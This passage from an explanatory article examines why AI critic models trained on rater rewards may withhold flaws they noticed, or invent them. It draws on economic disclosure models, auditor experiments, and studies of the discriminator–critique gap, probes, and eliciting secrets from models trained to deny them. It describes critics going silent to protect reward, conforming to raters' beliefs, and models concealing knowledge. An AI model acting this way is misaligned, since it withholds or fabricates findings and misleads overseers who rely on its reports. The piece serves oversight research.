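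The study's headline result is a 52% cut in hallucinations, which here means wrong programs that the solver submitted instead of abstaining. Hallucinations made up 61.9% of the solver's outputs on held-out tasks at the start and 28.6% at the end of the adaptive run. They ended at 60.8% in the binary run, 59.8% in the default run, and 62.2% for a solver that trained alone without any reward for abstaining. The 52% is the difference between the adaptive run's final rate and that of the default run, in which the auditor had stopped reporting flaws.

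Most of the improvement came from the solver, which learned when to abstain. The auditor caught fewer bugs than in the binary run, partly because the solver submitted fewer wrong programs. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the solver to answer every task, it failed 86% of those it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all tasks, so it had been skipping tasks it was more likely to fail. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the forced solver failed 85% of the time, about as often as the original model. It had become better at recognising its limits there but showed little sign of programming better.

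Swapping the partners gave similar results. The final pair scored 0.213 on the developers' scale. The final solver scored 0.176 with the original auditor, but the original solver scored only 0.085 with the final auditor. The study is therefore better evidence that bad rewards can stop an auditor from reporting flaws than that adaptive rewards can make one vigilant.

The study is also small. Each main result comes from a single run, and its 7B models are far weaker than the critics companies now use. The controller's final estimates for its eight sets of rewards were nearly equal, so it is hard to say which helped. Most importantly, the rewards came from running programs, so a test that exposed a real bug earned its reward even if no person would have understood the bug. The auditor went silent because of reward deductions, false-alarm penalties and its own failed attempts. The experiment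 did not include raters who can't confirm a true finding, and such raters would lower the expected reward for searching still further.

Penalizing an auditor for not reporting a faulty program requires knowing that the program is faulty. If there are no tests to show this, Agarwal and colleagues suggest random review, in which a judge checks a random sample of the answers the auditor did not flag.

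### Punishing a critic for what it knew

Penalizing a critic only for flaws it knew about might seem fairer. The critic would then lose reward if its reasoning shows that it noticed a timing bug and its critique doesn't mention the bug, but it would lose nothing if it never noticed the bug.

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, the economists Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) study a similar rule for sellers who can test their products more easily than consumers can. They find, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

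Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth £100 or £40, and the seller can't tell which without a test. If the law requires sellers to publish any test result, buyers know that a seller who publishes nothing hasn't tested, so they pay the average, £70. Testing would bring in £100 half the time and £40 the other half, which also averages £70. Because the test costs money, the seller doesn't test.

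Now suppose sellers may keep results to themselves. If buyers still paid £70 for a product without a published result, a seller could test, publish good results, hide bad ones and receive £85 on average. Buyers expect this, so they treat silence as a bad sign and pay only £40. A seller who never tests therefore gets only £40, and testing is worthwhile if it costs less than £30. Sellers test because buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has no result or is hiding a bad one. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. The seller in that model tests even at a cost when buyers can't see which test it chose, but would prefer not to test if buyers could see its choice.

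Punishing a critic only for hiding flaws it knows about resembles the mandatory rule. With the sceptical raters of the earlier example, reporting the timing bug lowers the critic's reward by 0.26 on average. A critic that finds the bug must either accept that loss or risk punishment for hiding it, while a critic that never looks avoids both. If reporting the bug raised its reward, the critic would report it without any threat. The punishment therefore gives the critic no new reason to search, and it adds a reason not to search when reporting lowers the reward.

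The rule still has some use. A critic may come across the timing bug while looking for something else, and a large enough punishment would make it report the bug. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm from critics searching less depends on how many subtle flaws they find by accident.

Dropping the punishment leads sellers to test again, but it would not necessarily lead a critic to look for flaws again. Sellers test because buyers pay less when no results are disclosed, but a rater who sees that the critic reported no flaws may simply conclude that the answer is sound. The critic also has no product to sell, so it gains from a good result only if it is rewarded for one.

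Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, examine the trade-off for dangerous products. Mandatory disclosure benefits consumers by revealing what firms already know, but firms learn more about risks when they can withhold bad news, so voluntary disclosure can be better for society overall. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) found that the same holds if firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm even if it took proper care, firms have no reason to prefer silence, and the two rules are equivalent.

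The equivalent for a critic is a penalty for every missed flaw, whether or not it knew about the flaw. If developers plant the timing bug in a program and deduct reward when the critique omits it, a critic that never looked loses as much reward as one that found it and kept quiet. Developers also don't have to work out what the critic knew. But a critic penalized only for omissions would list every flaw it could imagine, so developers must penalize false findings too.

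### Paying opposing sides to search

A good review needs both evidence of flaws and evidence that apparent flaws are harmless, but a single critic may have little reason to look for both. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can be better to pay two investigators to argue for opposite sides. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the argument.

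A decision-maker can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. They choose a policy if there is evidence for only that policy, and keep the status quo if there is evidence for both or neither. Contracts that pay for evidence are hard to write, so pay depends on the decision.

Suppose each search has a 60% chance of finding evidence, and a single investigator earns a fee if either policy wins. Searching one side gives a 60% chance of the fee. Searching both sides lowers that chance to 48%, because two successful searches cancel out. The second search takes effort and makes the fee less likely, so the investigator won't do it. With two investigators who each earn a fee only if their own side wins, each has a 24% chance of winning if both search. A fee of about 4.2 times the cost of a search is enough to make both search.

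A critic of the withdrawal program can face the same problem. Suppose it has found the timing bug, but another file might contain a lock that stops two withdrawals from overlapping. If the critic opens the file and finds the lock, the bug can't occur and the critic has no finding to report. A critic rewarded for accepted findings therefore does better by not opening the file. Developers could instead reward one model for establishing flaws and another for showing that claimed flaws are not real, much as debate training has two models argue before a judge.

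This arrangement discourages ignorance without requiring proof of what either model knew, because a flaw-finder that doesn't search gets no reward. Punishing the flaw-finder for hiding known flaws would add little, since it is already rewarded for reporting them. The same punishment could encourage the defender to read as little of the code as possible, because while looking for the lock it might notice a second bug that it would then have to disclose.

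Agarwal and colleagues warn that when several critics on the same side review one answer, they may leave the work to each other or copy each other's false alarms.

One side may also stop searching because the other has found evidence early. Beniers and colleagues point out that the most it can then achieve is the status quo, so it stops if that outcome pays nothing. Paying both sides for the status quo would keep them searching, but would also sometimes reward an investigator who did nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that having the investigators take turns costs less, because the second one's pay can depend on what the first one found. In a code review, the flaw-finder would go first, and the defender would then earn its reward by refuting the reported flaws.

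The case for opposing critics is strongest when raters give one score to the whole critique. If raters can judge each finding reliably, developers can reward a single critic separately for evidence on each side. The economic model also assumes that investigators can't forge evidence, whereas a language model can invent both a timing bug and a lock that prevents it. Opposing rewards give both models a reason to search, but a rater who can't confirm the bug may not be able to confirm the rebuttal either.

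## How sellers, subordinates and auditors withhold bad news

Like critics, sellers, workers and auditors report to people who can't easily check what they know. Sellers usually know more about a product than buyers do, workers often know more about a problem than their boss, and auditors know more about a company's accounts than the investors who rely on them. Economists have worked out when such people will disclose bad news, and experiments have tested some of their predictions. The theories don't fit critics exactly, mainly because a critic usually has no stake in making the answer look good, but they help explain when a reader can learn something from a critic's silence.

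### Why a seller might disclose everything

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may label the box with the exact number, with a minimum such as "at least three", or not at all. The seller can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale.

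Suppose a seller leaves a box unlabeled. If it held three apples, the seller could have written "at least three" and charged more. The same goes for every number above zero, so buyers conclude that the box is empty. Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven". Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to state the exact number.

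Economists call this unravelling, because the reasons for staying silent disappear for one group after another. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 disclosed their grades, the average among the silent students would be 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by disclosing too. The silent students' average would then fall to 2.45, so everyone above that would disclose, and so on down to 2.0.

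In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who earns more commission the more the buyer purchases. The salesman may conceal any of his data about the product but can't misreport them. He could always reveal everything, so he conceals data only if the buyer will then think at least as well of the product as the full data would justify. The buyer therefore never underestimates a product. A buyer who understands how the salesman behaves also doesn't overestimate products on average, so every estimate must be exactly right. The salesman therefore gains nothing by concealing data that matter to the buyer.

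The result depends on strong assumptions. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Grossman assumes that disclosures take almost no money or effort to communicate or check, and illustrates how this can fail with a doctor whose work on ulcers would take four years of medical training to explain. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is easy to say but hard to verify. A critic that has found the double withdrawal may have the same difficulty explaining it to a rater who knows little about how simultaneous requests interact.

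Grossman suggests warranties for cases where quality is hard to check directly. A buyer can't tell how well a car was built but can tell when it breaks down, and a seller who refuses to offer a full warranty against breakdowns gives buyers reason to suspect the car. The equivalent for a critic would be a penalty whenever a program it approved later failed. Raters wouldn't need to understand the bug in advance. But a bug that occurs once in a million runs might not appear until long after training, and someone would still have to trace the failure back to the review.

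### Do people distrust silence enough?

Unravelling requires listeners to be very suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed about each other.

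Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

A small calculation illustrates how much a few trusting listeners can matter. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the seller always knows it. A share $n$ of buyers treat silence as meaning average quality, 0.5, while the rest correctly work out the average quality of the products whose sellers stay silent. If the seller receives the average of what buyers would pay, the seller withholds any quality below

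$$T = \frac{n}{1+n}$$

If 20% of buyers are trusting, the seller hides the worst 17% of products, and if half are trusting, the worst third. The seller discloses everything only if every buyer is suspicious.

A buyer who pays too much for an unlabelled box finds out by opening it, but a rater who approves a clean verdict on the withdrawal program may never hear about the double withdrawal. Even a rater who reads thousands of critiques may therefore learn little about what critics leave out. Planted flaws can give raters this feedback if someone tells them afterwards which ones the critic didn't report.

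### When the seller may know nothing

Silence is also less suspicious if the speaker might have nothing to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a high-quality result but says nothing about a low-quality one, and buyers can't tell whether the silence means low quality or an inconclusive test.

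Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information, such as annual earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's price but not its future earnings. In the model now associated with the paper, a manager may or may not be informed, and an uninformed manager cannot prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, develop the same idea and find that informed managers disclose only some of what they know.

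Informed managers don't always disclose what they know. If they did, investors would take silence to mean that a manager was uninformed and would value the firm at the average, so any manager with worse than average news would gain by staying silent.

How much managers withhold is easy to calculate if the firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let $q$ now be the probability that the manager is informed, instead of the chance that a rater confirms a finding. An informed manager discloses any value above some threshold $t$ and withholds anything lower.

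Investors who hear nothing have two possibilities to consider. With probability $1-q$ the manager is uninformed, in which case the firm is worth 0.5 on average. With probability $qt$ the manager is hiding a value below $t$, in which case it is worth $t/2$ on average. A manager whose firm is worth exactly $t$ must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so

$$t = \frac{(1-q)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + qt\cdot\tfrac{t}{2}}{(1-q) + qt}$$

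Multiplying out gives $qt^2 + 2(1-q)t - (1-q) = 0$, and the positive solution is

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{1-q} - (1-q)}{q}$$

The manager is silent with probability $(1-q) + qt$, which simplifies to $\sqrt{1-q}$. The table gives the results for three values of $q$.

| Chance that the manager is informed | Threshold $t$ | Chance of silence | Chance of hidden bad news | Share of silences that hide bad news |
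|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 90% |

Even a small chance that a manager is uninformed lets informed managers hide a lot of bad news. When 99% of managers are informed, those whose news is in the worst 9% still stay silent. If every manager were informed, the disclosure threshold would be zero and unravelling would be complete.

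Concealment also doesn't always become less common as more managers are informed. Raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the threshold, but more managers have bad news to hide, so the overall chance of concealment rises slightly, from 21% to 22%. It peaks at 25% when three quarters of managers are informed.

Disclosure can also be partial because it is expensive. Smith describes a model by Verrecchia (1983) in which every manager is informed but pays a cost $c$ to disclose, which may include the cost of producing or verifying the evidence. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, managers withhold anything below $2c$. At a cost of 0.1, they withhold the worst 20% of news, and at a cost of 0.5 or more, they disclose nothing.

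Smith notes that real managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if they delay. The models leave out such motives by assuming managers care only about the firm's short-term price.

### What changes when the speaker is a critic

A critic that returns a clean verdict is in some ways like Dye's silent manager. The reader can't tell whether the critic missed a flaw or withheld one. The more often critics miss flaws by mistake, the less suspicious a clean verdict is.

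The comparison works best if the critic gains when the answer passes. This could happen if the same model wrote and reviewed a program and its training rewarded it for code that got through review. As the table suggests, making such a critic better at finding flaws might at first lead it to conceal more of them, because it would find more.

Even in this case, a critic usually can't prove that a program has no flaws, whereas an apple seller can prove that a box is full. Suppose 10% of programs are flawed and the critic finds 80% of the flaws. If it reports every flaw it finds, a program with a clean verdict has only a 2.2% chance of being flawed. If it reports nothing, the chance remains 10%. A sound program receives the same clean verdict from either critic. Unravelling starts when sellers with good news reveal it, but a critic rewarded when the program passes has no good news it can prove.

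Most critics differ from sellers because raters reward them for finding flaws. A critic therefore benefits from reporting a flaw, provided that it can convince the rater. In the earlier example, training discouraged the critic from reporting the double withdrawal because raters confirmed the finding only 37% of the time. A buyer who became more suspicious of silence would push a seller to produce evidence, but making raters more suspicious of clean verdicts would still leave the critic without evidence they could check.

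In Smith's account of Dye's model, the "uninformed" group can include managers who have information but no credible way to convey it. A critic that is certain of the timing bug but can't demonstrate it belongs in that group, because raters won't accept a report based on suspicion alone. They might accept a demonstration, and Verrecchia's model is then the better guide, because reporting the bug depends on how much work the demonstration takes.

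Suspicion of clean verdicts could also do harm. If a critic lost reward for every clean verdict, it could invent a flaw that raters can't refute. The disclosure models exclude this possibility because they rule out lying.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that any omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. A critic limited to five findings and trained on raters' approval would tend to report the five that raters were most likely to accept, so a reader who assumed, like the buyer, that nothing more important was left out could be wrong. If all five are about variable names, the reader can conclude that any other findings were harder to confirm, but not that they were less serious.

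### Telling the boss what the boss believes

Sellers want buyers to think well of a product. A critic is more like a worker who wants a supervisor to think well of the worker's judgement. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains how this can lead workers to conform to a supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective evaluation.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* summarises the model. A boss wants to know some number, such as the best value for part of a design. A worker can investigate, and more effort produces a more accurate estimate. The boss also has an estimate, but a less accurate one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the worker for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

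This does little harm if workers have no idea what the boss thinks, because their best guess at the boss's estimate is then their best guess at the truth. It becomes a problem when they have some hint of the boss's opinion.

Suppose the number is how many weeks a project will take. Let $v_S$ be the variance of the error in the worker's estimate, $v_B$ the variance of the error in the boss's, and $v_H$ the variance of the error in the worker's hint about the boss's estimate. If the errors are independent and there is no other information, the most accurate report gives the hint a weight of

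$$\frac{v_S}{v_S + v_B + v_H}$$

while the report that comes closest, on average, to the boss's estimate gives it a weight of

$$\frac{v_S + v_B}{v_S + v_B + v_H}$$

The worker's own estimate gets the remaining weight in each case. Suppose the worker estimates ten weeks, the boss seems to believe four, and the variances are $v_S = 1$, $v_B = 4$ and $v_H = 1$. The most accurate report is nine weeks, but the report that pays the worker best is five.

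More skill does not solve this. Even a worker who knew for certain that the project would take ten weeks would earn the most by reporting 5.2. A better hint makes the problem worse, because a worker who knows exactly what the boss thinks earns the most by repeating it.

A critic in training can infer a lot about its raters' opinions from their scores. It may learn to leave out timing bugs because raters tend to doubt them. It may also learn to report a memory leak in every program of a certain kind if raters tend to suspect that such programs leak. Prendergast's theory therefore covers both withholding and invention with one mechanism, whereas the seller models deal only with withholding.

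Prendergast finds that a firm may do best to avoid incentive pay altogether so that its workers stay honest, even though they then have less reason to work hard. Developers can't easily make the same choice, because a critic learns from its rewards and wouldn't learn to search for flaws without them.

They can instead give raters better information. The excess weight on the hint is $v_B/(v_S + v_B + v_H)$, which falls to zero when the boss's estimate is perfectly accurate. Raters who have a description of a planted bug can judge that bug nearly that accurately, so matching their opinion means matching the truth, at least as far as the description goes. Their opinions about flaws nobody planted are as inaccurate as before.

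### Marking down an auditor whose suspicion was justified

Like critics, financial auditors examine someone else's work and report what is wrong with it. *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it.

An auditor who discovers 40% of breaches and reports them all is therefore as good, by this measure, as one who discovers 80% and reports half. Two critics can likewise have the same recall of 40% but need different remedies. A critic that reports everything it finds needs more skill, or more time and evidence, while one that finds 80% and reports half could double its recall by reporting the rest.

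An auditor who suspects a breach usually has to investigate before knowing whether there is one. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) tested how superiors in audit teams judge staff who investigate their suspicions. The staff member's judgements and actions were the same in each case, but only some investigations uncovered a misstatement in the accounts. Superiors penalised staff whose suspicion was appropriate but whose investigation found no misstatement.

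Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the study and got the same result. Evaluators rewarded appropriate suspicion when it uncovered a misstatement and penalised it when it didn't. The researchers also tried a way of reducing the effect, which failed.

In the reporting-threshold model, critics lose reward because raters can't confirm a true finding. The auditors' superiors made a different error by letting the result affect their evaluation even though they could judge whether the staff member had acted sensibly. Proposals to show raters how carefully a critic worked might not prevent this error. If the critic explained why the balance update looked unsafe but no bug turned up, a rater might agree that the warning was reasonable and still score it as a false alarm.

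The bank might want such warnings even if most of them came to nothing, because a missed double withdrawal costs far more than an investigation. It could encourage them by rewarding suspicion even when it finds nothing, but such rewards could backfire. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer (abstract published by NC State, 2021) ran three experiments on rewards for "costly skepticism", meaning suspicion that is appropriate at the time but creates extra costs and finds no misstatement. Auditors who received such a reward became less sceptical on later tasks that contained warning signs, and less willing to tell their manager about serious ones.

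The researchers' explanation is that auditors regarded the reward as better than they had expected, so they felt they were ahead and avoided the risk and effort of further suspicion. Auditors with a history of receiving such rewards were more motivated to be sceptical, which suggests that the surprise was part of the problem.

There is little reason to expect this backfire in a critic. The training described earlier makes rewarded behaviour more common and applies the same scoring rule over thousands of critiques, so it resembles a history of rewards more than one surprise. The evaluators' bias is more likely to carry over, because the people who rate critics may also judge them by results.

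### Changing who the auditor answers to

In the experiments on suspicion, the auditors' superiors gained nothing by discouraging suspicion. Auditors may have a stronger reason to withhold bad news when the firm they audit chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this conflict of interest in a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution.

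Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. The auditors gave false readings, which goes beyond withholding. Grossman's seller can't lie because buyers can count the apples afterwards, but a pollution reading is harder to check once the auditor has left.

The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who re-checked their work. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and were substantially less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standards. The plants then reduced their emissions.

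The new system changed how auditors were chosen, paid and re-checked all at once, so comparing it with the old one can't establish how much each change contributed, or whether re-checking would have worked while plants still chose and paid their auditors. This matters for critics because developers could adopt one change without the others. For example, they could re-check a random sample of clean verdicts but still reward the critic for approving their own model's work.

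The evidence is still valuable because it concerns real audits that had consequences, and the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with better measurements. Emissions are also easier to re-check than many of the flaws that critics look for, because a second team can measure the same chimney. A second reviewer of the withdrawal program may miss the timing bug for the same reasons as the first.

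The readings just below the limit also suggest a way to look for bias without checking every report. If a company's system blocked any program with a flaw rated 7 or higher for severity, the company would have reason to look more closely if its critic rated suspiciously many flaws at 6. This check would not reveal flaws the critic had left out.

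## Measuring what a critic knows but does not say

A reader can't tell from a critique whether the critic missed a flaw or noticed it and left it out. To find out, researchers need other evidence of what the model knows, such as its yes-or-no judgement of whether an answer is flawed, or the activity inside its network. But this evidence can suggest knowledge that the model doesn't have.

### One model, three skills

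In 2022, Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to compare the flaws a model can detect with those it can describe. They trained a single language model on human examples of several tasks, including these three:

1. Write an answer, such as a summary of one aspect of a story.
2. Judge whether an answer contains any flaw.
3. Write a critique that names a flaw.

Because one model does all three, any mistake it can detect as a judge should also be within its reach as a critic.

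To put the skills on a common scale, they had the model write two answers to the same question and measured how well it could pick the better one using each skill. The judge picks the answer it considers less likely to be flawed. The critic writes one critique of each answer, and must name a flaw even if it has found none. A person then checks whether each critique is valid and how serious the problem is, and the answer with the less serious confirmed flaw wins.

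Suppose a model evaluates two summaries of a detective story, one that names the wrong murderer and one that is merely clumsy. It gives the first a 70% chance of being flawed and the second 40%, so when judging, it correctly picks the second. When critiquing, it complains that both are too long, and the person checking rejects both complaints. The critiques therefore don't help that person see which summary is better.

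The final score measures how the chosen answer compares with the first of the two. Choosing at random scores 50%, and choosing perfectly scores 75%, because the first answer is the better one half the time and the comparison is then a tie. The discriminator–critique gap is the judge's score minus the critic's.

| Task | What a critique must name | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A shortcoming of the summary | Positive |
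| 3-SAT (choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds) | A clause that fails | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | A wrongly answered question and its right answer | Negative |

On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. On most of the puzzles it may have narrowed as the models grew, but on RACE it widened. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques.

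A negative gap is more likely to mean that the critic has outside help than that the model can describe flaws it can't detect. Suppose a model can't tell whether a sum is right, but when a sum is wrong, it correctly guesses which digit is wrong half the time. It would judge sums no better than chance, but as a critic it would catch half the errors if a program checked each guess and threw out the bad ones. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would turn positive if the model had to assess its own critiques, but they didn't test this.

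The critic also had only one attempt per answer. When people reviewed eight critiques of each summary instead of one, they picked the better summary more often, though still less often than the judge did. So part of the gap came from asking for a single finding.

These models learned from examples of human critiques, not from ratings, so training for raters' approval can't explain the gap. To find out whether training on ratings makes a critic withhold findings, researchers would need to measure its gap before and after that training, because a gap measured only afterwards could have already existed.

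### What the gap counts

A model can recognise a flawed answer without knowing what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues point out that their judge might identify a summary's writer by style and guess that this person tends to make mistakes.

Such a cue can predict flaws well. Suppose two people write the same number of summaries, and 80% of the first writer's are flawed, compared with 20% of the second's. A model that flags everything by the first writer will flag 80% of the flawed summaries and 20% of the sound ones. It doesn't need to identify any specific flaw to do this, so its critiques may have no findings to withhold beyond a link between the writer and flawed work. Researchers can remove this cue by planting a flaw in one copy of an answer and leaving the other copy unchanged.

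The opposite mistake is to credit a critic with naming a flaw when it has only recognised that one exists. *RealCritic* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, that counts a critique as good if its overall verdict on the answer is correct. A critique that rejected the withdrawal program because of an imaginary memory leak would therefore count as good. *RealCritic* scores a critique by whether it leads to a better solution.

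An invented example shows what we can learn from a well-measured gap. The model reviews 100 flawed answers and 100 sound ones, and in every condition below it objects to 10 of the sound ones.

| What the model does | Flawed answers |
|---|---|
| Recognises that the answer is flawed | 80 |
| Names a real flaw without prompting | 55 |
| Names a real flaw when made to list everything | 70 |

If the critic recognises as flawed every answer in which it names a flaw, the 100 answers fall into four groups. The critic names a flaw unprompted in 55 and would name one in another 15 if asked. It recognises 10 more as flawed but would not name the flaw even if asked, and it does not recognise the remaining 20 as flawed.

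The 15 are the best evidence of withholding, but if the full list took five times as much computation as the ordinary critique, the model may have been unable to find some of those flaws when it wrote the critique. The 10 are harder to interpret. The model may have noticed a fault that it can't put into words, though it could then have at least reported a suspicion, or it may have relied on something like the writer's style. A few may be luck, since a model that objects to 10% of sound answers will probably also object to about 10% of flawed answers in which it has noticed nothing. That would account for about two of the 80.

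The comparison is fair only if the false-alarm rates are equal. A model made to list everything will object to far more sound answers, perhaps 40 of the 100. If the judge could also object to 40 sound answers, it might recognise 93 flawed ones, so comparing the longer list with the original 80 would understate the gap. To equalise the rates, researchers can have the model rate its own findings and discard the weakest until it objects to only 10 sound answers.

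### Asking for more findings

The simplest way to elicit the 15 is to tell the critic to report anything it suspects, which lowers its reporting threshold. But small changes in a prompt can, unfortunately, lower the threshold a lot.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked whether each program met the requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, and another also asked for a short explanation. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones when asked only for yes or no. When also asked to explain, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected about 380 correct ones.

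GPT-4o was prompted to give its verdict before its explanation, so it can't have become stricter by working through the problem as it explained. Being told it would have to justify the verdict seems to have been enough. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed, however, and Mistral Small became more lenient on another set of tasks. All five models are older than the critics companies now use, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size.

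A correct rejection doesn't show that the model found the bug. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs, and found that the models were mostly inventing failures. In 48% of the explanations, the model made a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often without an example that anyone could test. Another 14% added requirements that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

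Researchers can force the critic to name a flaw in every answer, as Saunders and colleagues did. McAleese and colleagues similarly forced CriticGPT to comment on particular passages. When a critic must name a flaw in every answer, any flaw it names in a sound answer is false. If 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed and the critic gives one finding for each answer, 920 of its findings are false even if it names a real flaw in 80 of the flawed answers.

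Forcing a critic to write critiques doesn't guarantee that it will search more widely for flaws. In one randomly chosen sample that Saunders and colleagues published, their largest model wrote five different critiques of a summary of a politician's views on human rights. All five were about the word "principals", which should have been "principles", and two of them proposed the wrong correction.

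In this example, the model could at least tell its good critiques from its bad ones. When asked how likely each critique was to be helpful, it gave the two wrong corrections less than 0.2 and the three right ones more than 0.5. Filtering forced findings by the critic's own rating can therefore remove some invented ones. But if the critic learned to rate findings from human judgements, the filter may also remove the finding about the double withdrawal, for the same reason raters doubted it.

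Getting other models to check the findings may not help much. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 AI agents, including some instructed to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious vulnerability. A single practical test showed that the vulnerability didn't exist. The paper also reports that the software project curl permanently closed its bug bounty program after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

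### Asking again after a clean verdict

A developer could instead let the critic write its normal review and then ask whether it left anything out. This takes little effort, but it relies on the critic to answer accurately.

There is some reason to doubt that questioning a critic would reveal what it knows. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) asked models how confident they were in their own solutions to maths problems. The average was 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. Asking two of the models to try again reduced the share of correct answers by three percentage points, apparently because they changed some right answers to wrong ones. Even when the researchers asked only about wrong solutions, accuracy rose by just one point. Producing a new solution is a different task from naming a flaw, but a critic under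 questioning could likewise abandon a correct verdict that the work has no flaws.

How the developer asks makes a large difference. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One model wrote advice suited to a woman but, when asked, said it didn't know the user's gender. Another followed a coded instruction that it would not reveal. The researchers then had a second, smaller model try to guess the secret with the help of various techniques.

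The most effective method was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This method and a similar one, in which the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, succeeded more than 90% of the time with these two kinds of secret. Both did worse with models trained never to say a particular word, though asking for the word in another language helped.

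For a critic, the equivalent would be to start its reply with "The most serious flaw I left out is". This wording implies that the critic left one out. The success rates above come from models that did have a secret, and the guesser knew what kind of secret to look for. A critic reviewing a sound program would still have to complete the sentence, so developers would need to test the method on programs they know to be sound and count how often the critic invents a flaw.

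### Reading the critic's activations

Another approach uses the critic's activations instead of its words. Activations are the numbers each layer of a model's network produces as it processes an answer. Researchers record them for answers they know to be right or wrong, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. If the probe works on new answers, the activations contain information about correctness.

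In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for hidden factual knowledge. They asked three models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book, and collected 1,000 attempts at each. They then measured how often different methods ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The probe did better than every method based on the models' outputs, by 40% on average. The advantage was 57% for one model and 14% for another.

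For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 usually answered BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although Gemma never generated that answer.

A critic could likewise recognise the double-withdrawal bug if someone suggested it, yet never write it down, however many critiques it produced. That would explain some of the 10 answers in the invented example, so it may be worth offering the critic a list of possible flaws to accept or reject. But suggestions can also produce false findings. When the researchers asked Gemma whether particular answers were true, it gave 98% to both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group".

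Other probe results are easier to misread. Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Yuan and colleagues trained a probe to detect wrong solutions to maths problems. It scored 0.95 on one small model, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.67. On four other models the probe scored between 0.72 and 0.85. Yuan and colleagues describe the model as concealing what it knows.

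However, the probe was poor at choosing between attempts at the same problem. Given 12 attempts, it picked a correct one 62% of the time for one model and 70% for another, compared with 56% and 72% for random choice. About nine in ten problems had at least one correct attempt. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal can be used to diagnose errors but not to fix them. A simpler explanation for much of the signal is that the probe detects hard problems, and a critic whose activations show only that a task is hard has no finding to withhold. Yuan and colleagues did find that wrong attempts scored higher than correct ones at the same problem, but the difference was slight for one of four models.

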